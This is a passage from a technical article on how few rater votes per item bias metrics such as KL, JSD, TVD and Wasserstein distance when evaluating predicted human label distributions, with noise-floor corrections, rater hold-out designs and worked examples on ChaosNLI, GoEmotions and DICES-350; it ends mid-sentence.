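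Expected squared error is lowest when the prediction is the mean of p̂, which is p. With two answers, TVD is the absolute error in A's share, so expected TVD is lowest when the predicted share is the median of A's share in p̂. Three votes can only produce shares of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the median is usually one of these four values, whatever p is. The median is 1 when the probability that all three raters choose A is more than one half, which happens if p_A is above 0.79. This threshold rises to 0.84 with four raters and 0.87 with five.

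For JSD, the simplest case is a single vote. If the vote is for A and the model gives A a probability q_A, then

JSD = ½ [2 ln 2 + q_A ln q_A − (1 + q_A) ln(1 + q_A)].

A vote for B gives the same expression with 1 − q_A in place of q_A. If 70% of the population prefers A, the expected JSD is 0.185 nats for a prediction of 0.70 and 0.179, near the minimum, for a prediction of 0.82. Because JSD has an upper limit and log loss does not, JSD penalizes overconfidence less than log loss does.

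The next table shows the prediction with the best expected score for three populations.

| True share for A | KL or MSE | JSD, one vote | JSD, three votes | TVD, one vote | TVD, three votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

JSD favours predictions that are somewhat too extreme, but the effect shrinks quickly as votes are added. The differences in score are small and would matter mainly when two models have similar scores. TVD distorts more, and not always in the same direction. For a population with a true share of 0.70, the prediction that scores best with three votes is slightly too cautious. A developer who chose a temperature by either metric on items with very few votes would still tend to make the model overconfident, especially if the population leans strongly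 one way on many of the items.

The TVD between a prediction and the vote proportions is not generally a proper scoring rule when the number of votes is finite, although Baan, Aziz and colleagues list this property as an advantage of their measure. If the human distribution p were known, TVD would be lowest when the prediction q equals p. With a finite number of votes, the vote proportions p̂ replace p, and a different q can have a lower expected TVD. The problem is clearest with one vote, when TVD is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the chosen answer. Expected TVD is then lowest when the model puts all the probability on the most popular answer.

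The problem barely affects Baan, Aziz and colleagues' own results, because the median of a vote share is always less than one vote away from its mean. With 100 votes and two answers, the best prediction under TVD is therefore within one percentage point of the truth, and the distortion should be about as small with ChaosNLI's three answers. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues call TVD asymptotically proper, meaning that the distortion disappears as the number of observations grows. They advise against relying on this to choose between models, because it is hard to know how many observations are enough. Baan, Aziz and colleagues ask for a better understanding of how many annotations researchers need. With three to five votes, TVD is risky for comparing models that differ in confidence.

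Soft accuracy is 1 − TVD, so it has the same weakness. Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities, can also favour a wrong prediction. In an example from Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, an event has a true probability of 0.25, but a forecast of 0.10 has a better expected score than the correct forecast of 0.25 with one, two, five, six or ten observations.

### Wasserstein distance on rating scales

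With two possible answers, Wasserstein distance equals TVD, so it has all of TVD's problems. Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* that, for any fixed number of votes per item, there is some divided population for which a prediction of complete agreement has the lowest expected distance. With 100 votes, more than 99.3% of that population must prefer the same answer, so the result matters in practice mainly for small pools.

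The distortion can be larger on longer scales. Suppose a population spreads its ratings evenly from 1 to 5. With one rating per item, the correct prediction has an expected Wasserstein distance of 1.6, while a prediction that everyone will answer 3 does better, at 1.2. With three ratings per item, the correct prediction has an expected distance of 0.87. A prediction that puts a third of the probability on each of 2, 3 and 4 still does better, at 0.82, even though it rules out ratings of 1 and 5, which 40% of the population gives.

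Thorarinsdottir and colleagues found the same tendency for continuous quantities. In simulations with up to 25 observations drawn from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, predictions concentrated on a few evenly spaced points had a lower expected distance than the true distribution. They concluded that the metric seems to encourage predictions with too little spread.

Squaring the differences between cumulative shares, instead of taking their absolute values, removes the problem:

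Σ_j (F_p̂(j) − F_q(j))².

Like the Wasserstein distance, the Cramér distance treats a near miss on a rating scale as better than a distant one, but its expected value is lowest for the true distribution with any number of votes. Bellemare and colleagues compared the two by training networks to predict the year of a song's release, between 1922 and 2011, from 90 features of the recording. Each song has only one year, which is like having one vote per item. A network trained to minimise the Wasserstein distance to these single years did significantly worse than one trained on the Cramér distance, even when they scored both by Wasserstein distance.

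These results complicate the 2025 LeWiDi competition's change of metrics. The organisers dropped cross-entropy, which ranks models correctly in expectation with any number of votes, in favour of Manhattan and Wasserstein distances, which lack this property. Training on absolute differences, as PromotionGo did, pulls predictions towards the median vote share, which differs from the population's share when each item has few votes.

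### Noisy entropies weaken entropy correlation

Entropy correlation does not change if every item's observed entropy is too low by the same amount, but random variation in the size of that error lowers the correlation. In the thousand identical pairs at the start, the vote entropies range from 0 to 1 bit purely by chance, so no model can predict which pairs will have high or low entropy.

If the model's predictions are related to the votes only through p, the observed correlation is roughly a product:

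r(prediction, votes) ≈ r(prediction, truth) × r(truth, votes).

Here each r is a correlation between entropies. The relation is exact if the average entropy of the votes increases linearly with the true entropy. A perfect predictor has r(prediction, truth) = 1, so the second factor is the highest expected score any model can reach.

This ceiling depends on the items as well as the number of votes. Three votes on a two-way choice can have only two entropies, 0 if the raters agree and 0.918 bits if they don't. Suppose half the items in a dataset are unanimous in the population and half are evenly divided. The correlation between a perfect predictor's entropies and those of the three votes is then 0.77. If half the items are instead evenly divided and half have a 70/30 split, the correlation is only 0.13, because the items' true entropies differ much less.

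ChaosNLI is closer to the second case, since its main parts contain only items on which five earlier raters had disagreed. This helps explain why the entropy of a few votes correlated weakly with the entropy of all 100 in Kohli's data. The correlation was 0.44 for three votes, 0.74 for ten and 0.85 for twenty. If the 100 votes stand in for the population, a perfect model tested against three votes per item would have an entropy correlation of only about 0.44. A reported correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 on such data could therefore come from a good model tested against a few votes per item or a poor model tested against many.

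The same caution applies to AUROC when the votes determine which items count as contested. If "contested" means that four raters split evenly, chance alone determines the label in the opening example, and a perfect model does no better than random guessing.

### A test on 20 votes per item

Kohli's experiments on ChaosNLI can test these predictions about KL and entropy correlation. In the main experiment, Kohli used all 100 votes per item for both training and scoring. In the rerun, Kohli used 80 for training and held out the other 20 for scoring. Kohli did not compare the two sets of scores to measure the effect of pool size, so neither the changes in the table below nor the predictions for them are Kohli's.

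| | 100 test votes | 20 test votes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, trained on vote proportions | 0.136 | 0.171 | +0.035 |
| KL, best label smoothing | 0.177 | 0.212 | +0.035 |
| Entropy correlation, trained on vote proportions | 0.643 | 0.577 | × 0.90 |
| Entropy correlation, trained on majority labels | 0.487 | 0.425 | × 0.87 |

With three answers and n votes, the predicted noise floor for KL is 1/n nats, which is 0.05 with 20 votes and 0.01 with 100. Going from 100 votes to 20 should raise the scores by about 0.04. The actual rise was 0.035. We would expect it to be slightly smaller than predicted because the formula overstates the floor on items where hardly anyone chooses one of the answers.

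The theory also predicts that the gap between the models should stay the same. It was 0.041 with 100 votes and 0.041 with 20. (The rerun included only two levels of label smoothing, 10% and 30%, and 0.177 is the better of their two scores in the main experiment. If the 10% level was the better one in the rerun, its KL rose by 0.030.)

With twenty votes, the predicted factor of 0.85 would lower the correlation from 0.643 to 0.55 for training on votes and from 0.487 to 0.41 for training on majority labels. Both fell by somewhat less. The two label-smoothing models fell from 0.487 and 0.460 to between 0.405 and 0.417. All these changes are in the predicted direction and of about the predicted size, but they don't confirm the product rule in detail. If the first two correlations had both been multiplied by 0.85, the advantage of training on votes over training on majority labels would have narrowed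 from 0.156 to 0.133, but it narrowed only to 0.152. This discrepancy could be chance, since each correlation varied by nearly 0.02 between training runs in the main experiment.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pool size, because the training labels also used fewer votes, 80 instead of 100. This probably had little effect. When Kohli varied the number of training votes separately, going from 50 to 100 lowered KL by only 0.002 and raised entropy correlation by 0.004. The rerun's scores are therefore probably worse mostly because there were fewer test votes. The vote-trained classifier's KL rose by 26%, and a reader who didn't know the pool sizes would conclude that the classifier itself had become worse.

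## Correcting scores for pool size

Four votes provide little information about one item, but a thousand items with four votes each can give an accurate average score. For some metrics, a researcher can calculate from the votes how much noise they add and subtract it exactly. For others, including KL and JSD, any correction requires assumptions about the raters.

### What one, two or many votes per item can show

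In a choice between A and B, a single vote is for A with probability p, so one vote per item is enough to estimate the average of p, or of anything linear in p. Two votes are both for A with probability p², so two votes per item are enough to estimate the average of p² too. The expected value of any number calculated from n votes is a polynomial in p of degree n or less, so quantities that are not polynomials in p have no exactly unbiased estimate.

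| Votes per item | Averages that have an unbiased estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | Vote share, cross-entropy, differences between two models' KL or squared error |
| 2 | Squared error, rate of disagreement between raters |
| k | Any polynomial in p up to degree k |
| No fixed number | Entropy, KL, JSD, TVD |

Suppose two models have average log losses of 0.62 and 0.65 nats on single votes. The first model's KL is lower by an estimated 0.03 nats, but a researcher cannot determine either KL from one vote per item because that requires the entropy of p, which contains a logarithm. Ahdritz and colleagues show that two votes per item are enough if the researcher replaces entropy with a quadratic measure of spread, which they call Brier entropy.

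Judging a single item takes far more votes. *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2026) shows that a number of votes proportional to 1/JSD is enough to tell which of two known distributions produced them. The JSD between a 70/30 and a 50/50 split is 0.021 nats, and telling them apart with a 5% risk of error takes about 60 votes. Between 70/30 and 60/40, the JSD is 0.0055 nats, and telling them apart at the same risk takes about 240 votes.

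### Subtracting the noise from squared error

Mimori and colleagues start from the plug-in squared error,

(1/N) Σ_i Σ_k (p̂_ik − q_ik)².

Noise in the votes adds p_k(1 − p_k)/n to each term on average. The researcher doesn't know p, and using p̂ instead gives too small a correction, because small pools look too unanimous. On average, p̂_k(1 − p̂_k) is only (n − 1)/n times p_k(1 − p_k). Dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes up the difference, so the term to subtract is

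p̂_k(1 − p̂_k) / (n − 1).

The proof uses pairs of different raters. Two independent raters both choose answer k with probability p_k², so the share of pairs in which both chose it is an unbiased estimate of p_k². The plug-in score uses p̂_k² instead, which also pairs each rater with themselves.

The same idea gives the corrected score a simple form. Code a vote for A as 1 and a vote for B as 0. With two votes, the corrected squared error for A is

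(y₁ − q)(y₂ − q),

and with more votes it is the average of this product over all pairs of raters. If the model is right, the two deviations are independent with mean zero, so their product averages zero.

The table shows the correction for four raters, an evenly divided population and a model that correctly predicts 0.5.

| Vote | Probability | Plug-in squared error | Correction | Corrected score |
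|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0, either way | 1/8 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 3 to 1, either way | 1/2 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0 |
| 2 to 2 | 3/8 | 0 | 0.083 | −0.083 |
| Average | | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0 |

Negative scores on individual items are normal, and rounding them up to zero would bring the bias back.

The correction needs at least two votes per item and independent raters, but the raters need not have firm opinions. Li and colleagues allow for people who might answer the same question differently on another occasion. If each randomly drawn rater votes once, the variance of the vote share is still p(1 − p)/n.

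Mimori and colleagues tested the correction on the perfect predictor described in the previous section, with two or five simulated votes on each of 100 to 10,000 items. The corrected scores were much closer to the true value of zero than the plug-in scores were, even with two votes per item. Adding items does not reduce the bias of the plug-in score.

The number of items does affect the precision of the corrected score. With a perfect model and 1,000 items on which raters are evenly divided, the score's standard error is 0.008 for two votes per item and 0.003 for four. A model that is off by 9 percentage points on every item has a squared error of 0.008, so it would be hard to distinguish from a perfect model using two votes per item.

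If pool sizes vary, the correction must use each item's own pool size, n. Weighting the items equally is best if their scores differ mainly because the items differ, and weighting them in proportion to n is best if the scores differ mainly because of noise in the votes. Mimori and colleagues used equal weights.

They also applied the correction to images of blood cells, each sorted into one of 22 types by an average of 5.67 laboratory technologists. A plain classifier had a corrected error of 0.0435. Averaging its predictions over several altered copies of each image reduced this to 0.0378. Because the correction removes the noise floor from both numbers, the 13% reduction estimates the reduction in real error.

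### Calibration error and disagreement

Binned calibration error needs a smaller correction. If bin j holds n_j items, Mimori and colleagues replace its squared distance from the diagonal with

(q̄_j − p̄_j)² − s_j² / (n_j − 1),

where s_j² is the variance of the vote shares in the bin. They then weight the bins by size as before. The subtracted term estimates how far chance moves the bin's mean vote share. With four votes on each of 10 evenly divided items, it averages 0.006, as much as a real miscalibration of 8 percentage points would add.

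This correction uses only the variation between items, so it works even with one vote per item, but it needs at least two items in each bin. Subtracting the corrected calibration error from the corrected squared error gives an estimate of the error within bins, which a reliability diagram does not show.

The plug-in estimate of the rate of disagreement between raters is also biased in small pools. Suppose four raters split three to one. The plug-in estimate is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375. The four raters form six pairs, and three of those pairs disagree, so the unbiased estimate is 0.5. The plug-in estimate is lower because it in effect draws two raters with replacement, and a quarter of the draws pair a rater with themselves.

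For a two-way choice, the unbiased disagreement rate is n/(n − 1) times the plug-in rate. It is right only on average, since a two-to-two vote gives 0.667 and no population's rate can exceed 0.5. In a reliability diagram for disagreement, uncorrected rates from four raters would put a perfect model's points a quarter too low, so the model would seem to miss nonexistent differences between items.

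### Corrections for entropy and KL

Since KL(p‖q) is the cross-entropy minus H(p), correcting an average KL only requires estimating the average entropy of p. This estimate is the same for every model, so it cannot change their ranking.

The Miller-Madow correction adds (K′ − 1)/(2n) nats to the entropy of the votes, where K′ is the number of answers that received at least one vote. It assumes that the pool is large enough for the approximation in the previous section to hold, and that every answer with real support has received a vote. A unanimous vote gets no correction, even though a divided population may have produced it. A two-to-two vote has a corrected entropy of 1.18 bits, which is more than the maximum of 1 bit for two answers.

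Bayesian estimators start from a prior, a description of which values of p are likely before anyone votes. The usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters determine whether it gives more weight to near-unanimity or to even splits. The simplest version for two answers treats every value of p as equally likely. The table compares average estimates, in bits, from four votes.

| Population | True entropy | Entropy of votes | Miller-Madow | Uniform prior |
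|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every item split 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Every item split 95/5 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Every item unanimous | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| All splits equally common | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The uniform prior is exactly right in the bottom row, where it matches the items, and badly wrong for unanimous items.

When there are many possible answers, any single symmetric Dirichlet prior largely fixes the entropy in advance. The Nemenman-Shafee-Bialek (NSB) estimator avoids this by averaging over many such priors, so that all levels of entropy are about equally likely before seeing the data. It still treats all answers alike and uses no information from other items, so it tends to overestimate entropy in datasets where most items are clear.

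A third approach fits one prior to the votes on all items. If most pools in a dataset are unanimous, the fitted prior raises the estimated probability that a unanimous pool comes from a population that also agrees. This assumes that the items are similar enough to share a prior and that the prior has a suitable shape. A single Dirichlet distribution may fit badly if a dataset mixes near-unanimous items with evenly divided ones, so some researchers use a mixture of several.

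None of these methods can estimate entropy well from three votes on a long list of answers. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, tested them on a population split evenly among seven answers, which has an entropy of 2.81 bits. With three votes, the plug-in estimate was too low by 1.50 bits, Miller-Madow by 1.12 and NSB by 0.79.

### The lowest possible error on GoEmotions

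Inoshita's main analysis uses GoEmotions, a set of 57,828 Reddit comments labelled for emotion by an average of 3.4 raters each. Inoshita grouped the labels into seven classes and asked how often a randomly drawn rater would disagree with the best single answer. For each comment, this lowest possible error is 1 minus the largest p_k.

| Estimator | Average entropy (bits) | Lowest possible error |
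|---|---|---|
| Vote proportions | 0.713 | 0.258 |
| Mixture of Dirichlet priors, shared across items | 1.327 | 0.379 |
| NSB | 1.393 | 0.391 |

A public classifier had an error of 0.388. Based on the vote proportions, a better model could lower this by 13 percentage points, but based on the NSB entropy estimator, the classifier had already reached the lowest achievable error. The choice of estimator matters as much for predicted distributions, because replacing the plug-in entropy with NSB would lower every model's estimated KL by 0.68 bits.

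Inoshita also tested the estimators on 100 artificial datasets with a known lowest error of 0.261. With three votes per item, the estimate from vote proportions was too low by 0.072 and the NSB estimate was too high by 0.064, while the shared prior's estimate was off by only 0.001. The test favoured the shared prior because the artificial data came from the family of distributions it assumes. Even so, the shared prior's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 75 of the 100 datasets with three votes per item, and in 89 with five.

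Given this uncertainty, Inoshita reports a range and claims only that at least about a third of the classifier's error is unavoidable, which holds even under the most conservative estimate. In some estimates, the unavoidable share exceeds 100%. Inoshita treats such values as a warning that the estimated limit is wrong, that test votes have leaked into the model, or that the two numbers use different scoring rules, rather than as evidence of superhuman performance.

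### Simulating a noise floor

For metrics without an exact correction, a researcher can simulate the score that a perfect predictor would get:

1. Choose a distribution for each item.
2. Draw as many simulated votes from it as the item has real votes.
3. Score the distribution against the simulated votes, with the same code and the same treatment of zeros as in the real test.
4. Average over the items, and repeat the whole simulation perhaps a thousand times.

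The average of the repetitions is the noise floor, and their spread shows how much scores vary by chance.

Suppose a population is split evenly between two answers and three raters are sampled. The raters are unanimous a quarter of the time, which gives a JSD of 0.311 bits. Otherwise they split two to one, which gives 0.021 bits. The floor is therefore 0.25 × 0.311 + 0.75 × 0.021 = 0.093 bits. That is about twice the 0.047 bits of the overconfident necklace model, whose prediction was off by 20 percentage points. If 95% of the population agrees, the floor falls to 0.038 bits, so the same floor can't be used for every dataset.

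The distribution in step 1 can be the model's own prediction. The simulation then tests whether the real votes could plausibly have come from that distribution. A real score far above the simulated ones shows that they could not. A score below the simulated ones may also indicate a fault. For example, if a model predicts 90% for A on every item and all raters choose A, its KL is 0.105 nats. The simulated floor with three votes per item is higher, at 0.153, because some simulated votes are for B.

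Comparing models requires using the same floor for all of them, based on a distribution fitted to the human votes. If each model's floor were based on its own predictions, a model that predicts more disagreement would usually get a higher floor. Simulating votes from the raw vote proportions would make the shared floor too low. With three raters, the floor for squared error would be a third below the true one, because every unanimous pool would produce only unanimous simulated votes.

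Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, provide a simulator that could supply such a distribution. It draws a p for each item from a Dirichlet distribution fitted to real votes, then draws votes from that p. Their fits imply the following squared errors with three raters per item. (The errors are for one of the two answers.)

| Dataset | Perfect predictor | Same average prediction for every item |
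|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 0.061 | 0.128 |
| Offensiveness of texts (D3code) | 0.065 | 0.087 |

A score of 0.085 would be well over halfway to perfect on the toxicity data, but barely better than a constant prediction on D3code.

A poor fit makes the floor inaccurate. Pandita and colleagues checked their fits by comparing the overall share of each answer with its share in the real data, which does not test whether the items vary by the right amount. Their fit to one set of job-related tweets implies that the share of raters choosing the most common answer has a standard deviation of only 1.2 percentage points across tweets. If that were true, the raters' disagreement would have almost nothing to do with what the tweets said. A researcher can check the variation between items by comparing the proportion of unanimous pools in the simulated and real data.

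### Correcting correlations

Noise in the votes lowers correlations too, and the traditional remedy is to divide by the square root of the votes' reliability:

r_corrected = r_observed / √reliability.

Reliability is the share of variance in observed votes or ratings that comes from real differences between items. For the vote share in a two-way choice, it is the variance of p divided by the variance of p̂. With three raters, the toxicity and D3code fits imply reliabilities of 0.53 and 0.25, so a perfect model's predictions would correlate with the vote shares at only 0.73 and 0.50.

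In *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) used this correction to compare language models with people. Both rated from 0 to 6 how strongly certain properties apply to a word. The word appeared either alone or in a sentence written to weaken or strengthen the association.

| Condition | Reliability of eight raters' mean | Highest expected correlation | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
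|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Weakening sentence | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Strengthening sentence | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The models' raw correlations are higher for isolated words than for words in weakening sentences. After correction the two results are almost equal, so the raw difference may arise because raters agree less about words in context.

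A high corrected correlation doesn't mean that the ratings match, because correlation doesn't measure differences in average rating. For isolated words, the models' average was 2.18 and the human average was 3.23.

The correction also magnifies uncertainty. The ceiling for three votes in Kohli's data is about 0.44, so an entropy correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.68 after correction. If the true ceiling were 0.35, the corrected value would be 0.86. Dividing by the ceiling widens the confidence interval by the same factor as it raises the correlation, and a corrected value can exceed 1. The ceiling also has to come from the same dataset, since it depends on the items.

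The formula assumes that errors in the human data average zero and are uncorrelated with the true value, which holds for vote shares but not for the entropy of a small pool. Instead of using entropy, a researcher can correlate the model's predicted rate of disagreement with the unbiased rate from pairs of raters. With four raters per item, the researcher can split them into two pairs and estimate reliability from the correlation between the pairs' disagreements. Another option is to simulate the highest expected correlation in the same way as a noise floor. Researchers who only want to rank models on the same votes need no correction, because every model's correlation is divided by the same number.

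### More items or more raters

A researcher collecting 1,000 votes could get two on each of 500 items or ten on each of 100. Pandita and colleagues simulated this choice for two models. Model A drew its answers from the same distribution as the human raters, and model B drew from the same distribution with 30% noise mixed in. The table shows the smallest total number of votes with which a significance test could tell the models apart, and the number of raters per item that worked best.

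| Dataset | Accuracy | TVD | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 votes, 1 rater | 1,000 votes, 120 raters | 1,000 votes, 200 raters |
| DICES-350 (chatbot safety) | 1,000 votes, 1 rater | 500 votes, 80 raters | 1,000 votes, 300 raters |
| D3code | 2,500 votes, 2 raters | 1,000 votes, 140 raters | 1,000 votes, 100 raters |

Adding items worked better for measuring agreement with the majority vote, while adding raters worked better for measuring distances between distributions. Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that three to five raters are often too few and that researchers often need more than ten. Homan, Korn and colleagues had already found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that extra raters often help more than extra items when the answers are numerical ratings.

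The largest pools in the table would suit a real test poorly, because a thousand votes from 200 raters per item cover only five items. Five items are enough in a simulation where model B has the same kind of fault on every item, but five prompts can't represent everything people ask a chatbot. The best pool size also depended on the statistical method. For TVD, confidence intervals on these three datasets were narrowest with only five to seven raters per item.

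The simulated models gave individual answers rather than probabilities, with as many answers per item as there were raters, so larger pools also reduced the noise in the models' own distributions. Pandita and colleagues list this as a limitation. A model that outputs q directly has no such noise, and the best design for testing it can be quite different.

For squared error and cross-entropy, the difference between two models' scores on an item is linear in the vote shares. Let V be the variance of the true difference across items, and W the average noise variance from a single vote. With N items and n votes on each, the average difference has variance

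(V + W/n) / N.

If the total number of votes is fixed at B = Nn, this equals (nV + W)/B, which is smallest when n = 1. To rank two models by a proper metric, a researcher should therefore spread the votes over as many items as possible, unless new items are expensive. If preparing an item costs as much as c votes, the best pool size is √(cW/V). For example, if c = 4 and W = 4V, the best pool size is four raters.

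Measuring how far a model is from the population takes larger pools. For a perfect model scored with 1,000 votes on evenly divided items, the corrected squared error has a standard error of 0.011 with two votes on each of 500 items, and 0.004 with ten votes on each of 100. The advantage of larger pools shrinks if the model is much worse on some items than on others, because a sample of 100 items may then be unrepresentative. A pilot study can estimate these sources of variance before the main collection. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* covers generalizability theory, a method for choosing the numbers of items and raters needed to reach a target reliability.

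These calculations treat votes on different items as independent, but in practice the same person usually rates many items. If a pool includes several unusually strict raters, their strictness affects every item they judge and doesn't average out across those items. The correction for squared error is still unbiased if the raters of each item are independent draws from the population, but its uncertainty is larger than the formulas give.

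*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by resampling real votes. In the toxicity data, the same raters labelled all 20 comments in a batch. Separating two simulated models by KL took 500 votes when the resampling ignored the batches and 2,500 when it kept them together, and the best pool size rose from one rater per item to 40. For Jensen-Shannon distance, the required total rose from 500 to 1,000. Confidence intervals for a model's score should therefore come from resampling raters as well as items, which is possible only if the dataset records who cast each vote.

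## Why raters must be held out, and how to split them

The corrections in the previous section assume that the model made its prediction without seeing the votes used to score it. If the model saw them, the noise in those votes no longer counts against the prediction, which can even look perfect.

Suppose four raters judge each pair of answers, the population is evenly divided on every pair, and a lookup table predicts the vote proportions of those same four raters. Its squared error and KL on their votes are zero. On the votes of four new raters, its expected squared error would be 0.125, twice that of a model that always predicts 0.5. Its KL would be infinite on an expected 12% of the pairs, those where the first four raters all agreed and at least one new rater disagreed with them.

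The oracle that Baan, Aziz and colleagues tested on ChaosNLI was a lookup table of this kind. Its average TVD and entropy error were therefore 0.00, but such a score is not evidence that a model can predict anything.

For squared error, the effect of shared votes has a simple form:

E[(q − p̂)²] = E[(q − p)²] + p(1 − p)/n − 2 Cov(q, p̂).

The first term is the real error and the second is the noise in the test votes. The third contains the covariance between the prediction and the votes over repeated draws of raters. This covariance is zero if the prediction does not depend on those votes. For the lookup table, the three terms are 0.0625, 0.0625 and −0.125.

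A rater is held out if nobody used their votes on the test items to build or select the prediction. Selection is easy to overlook. Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally good prompts for a judge and reports the one with the lowest error against those votes. If the scores have independent standard errors of 0.008, the reported error will be too low by about 0.015 on average.

### Items, votes, raters and populations

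A researcher can hold out four different things, and each supports a different claim.

| Held out | What leaks otherwise | Claim that the test supports |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Memorised votes or labels | The model can predict votes on new items |
| Votes on the same item | Chance variation in those votes | The model can predict further votes on that item |
| Individual raters | Personal habits, such as strictness | The model can predict people it has no votes from |
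| Whole populations | Tastes and training that one group shares | The predictions carry over to another group |

Holding out items also holds out their votes, as long as nobody uses those votes for calibration or selection. Items that share a prompt should go in the same split. If 14 answers to a prompt are in the training data and a fifteenth is in the test set, the model may already have learned how much people disagree about that prompt. If the dataset is public, its items and votes may also have been in the language model's pretraining data.

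Holding out votes but not raters is enough if the aim is to complete a dataset, for example by predicting ten more votes on an item from the three it already has. However, one person's votes on different items can then end up in both the training and test sets. In Kohli's rerun with 80 training votes and 20 test votes, the same crowd worker may have contributed to both.

Raters must be held out because some people are consistently stricter than others. Suppose a rater's chance of calling a conversation unsafe is the population's share for that conversation plus a personal amount, which is positive for strict raters and negative for lenient ones. If this amount has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a fixed group of four raters will typically be 10 points stricter or more lenient than the population. A model trained on their votes learns this bias. Detecting it requires new raters,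 because the same four people would bring the same bias to new conversations. A group of 104 raters would typically be off by only 2 points.

The DICES-350 dataset allows a test of both items and raters. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States judge the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 votes per conversation. A researcher could train a model on 280 conversations and 70 raters, which divides the ratings into four blocks:

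| | 70 training raters | 34 new raters |
|---|---|---|
| 280 training conversations | 19,600 (training) | 9,520 |
| 70 new conversations | 4,900 | 2,380 |

Only the 2,380 ratings at the bottom right test whether the model can predict how new people will judge new conversations. If its error, corrected for noise, is higher there than at the bottom left, the model may have learned the habits of the 70 training raters. The 34 new raters could also be unusual by chance, so the researcher should repeat the split with different raters held out.

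### Choosing contested items

Researchers often report a separate score for items that divide people. If they choose these items using the same votes they later use for scoring, they also pick items where the votes split only by chance.

In the earlier example of a thousand pairs on which 70% of the population prefers A, four raters will split two to two on about 265 pairs. The votes on these pairs have an entropy of 1 bit, although the true entropy is 0.88. A model that predicts 0.5 has a squared error of zero against these votes, while the correct prediction of 0.7 has an error of 0.04. With four new votes on each of these pairs, the correct prediction has the lower expected error, 0.053 compared with 0.093 for 0.5.

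Larger pools reduce this problem, but it can return if the researcher keeps only the most extreme items. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 ratings, from 1 to 5, for each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts. The researchers ranked the answers by the entropy of their ratings and formed subsets ranging from the top 2% to the top 16%. Models' scores correlated less with the average human rating in these subsets than in the full set. The same 25 ratings determined both which answers entered the subsets and their average ratings.

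In the extreme case where 750 two-way items all have a 70/30 population and 25 votes each, chance alone would make about 29 of them split 13 to 12, in one direction or the other. The top 4% by entropy, 30 items, would then look almost evenly divided even though they are no more divisive than the rest. Real answers differ in how much they divide people, so chance probably explains less of the disagreement in Jiang and colleagues' subsets. The selection also makes it harder for any model to correlate with the average ratings, because answers with evenly spread ratings have averages near 3, which leaves little variation between them.

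A researcher can avoid selecting on noise by using some votes to choose items and the rest to score predictions, such as 10 and 15 of the 25. For ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues chose items by their five old votes and then collected 100 new votes on each. Selecting by a property that doesn't depend on the votes, such as the type of prompt, is also safe.

### Split halves

A distance of 0.2 between a predicted distribution and the votes is hard to interpret without knowing how much raters differ from one another. The simplest human benchmark is the distance between the vote proportions of two random halves of each item's raters, averaged over items and repeated splits.

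This is a lenient benchmark because both halves are noisy. With n raters, the expected squared difference in A's share between the halves is 4p(1 − p)/n, but between a perfect prediction and all n votes it is only p(1 − p)/n. With four raters and an evenly divided population, these are 0.25 and 0.0625. A model that predicted 0.93 for A on every pair would have about the same expected squared error as the human halves, despite being wrong by 43 percentage points.

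Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2025) used split halves in *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, a study of solidarity with migrants. Trained student assistants sorted passages from speeches into ten categories, including four kinds of solidarity and four of anti-solidarity. On passages with at least three human labels, the average JSD was 0.35 between the human halves and 0.48 to 0.50 between individual language models and the human votes.

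The models seem to differ from people more than people differ from each other, but the two comparisons are not equivalent. Each passage had only about three to five votes, so each half of the human votes contained between one and three. Each model gave a single label, which the researchers treated as a prediction with 100% probability. The next table shows the effect in a simpler case, with four raters and a population split evenly between two answers.

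| Comparison | Expected JSD (bits) |
|---|---|
| Two raters against the other two | 0.28 |
| A model certain of A, against all four | 0.35 |
| A model that correctly predicts 0.5, against all four | 0.06 |

The certain model does worse than the human halves, while the correct prediction's distance is less than a quarter of theirs. The German results therefore don't measure how well the individual models could predict disagreement if the researchers asked them for probabilities.

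Kostikova and colleagues also combined the labels of three open-weight models into a distribution. Its JSD from the human votes was 0.39, lower than that of any individual model. They see this as a sign that strong models reproduce human patterns of disagreement. But because JSD is convex, the JSD of an averaged prediction is never higher than the average JSD of the individual predictions. Some improvement was therefore likely even if the models disagreed with each other on different passages than the people did. Correlating the entropy of the models' labels with the entropy of the human votes across passages would be a more direct test.

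### Twenty votes against the hundred that contain them

The two groups in a human benchmark don't have to be the same size. For example, Baan, Aziz and colleagues scored samples of 20 ChaosNLI votes against all 100 votes on the same items.

The 20 votes make up a fifth of their own target. If p̂₂₀ is the share of one answer among them and p̂₈₀ is its share among the other 80, then

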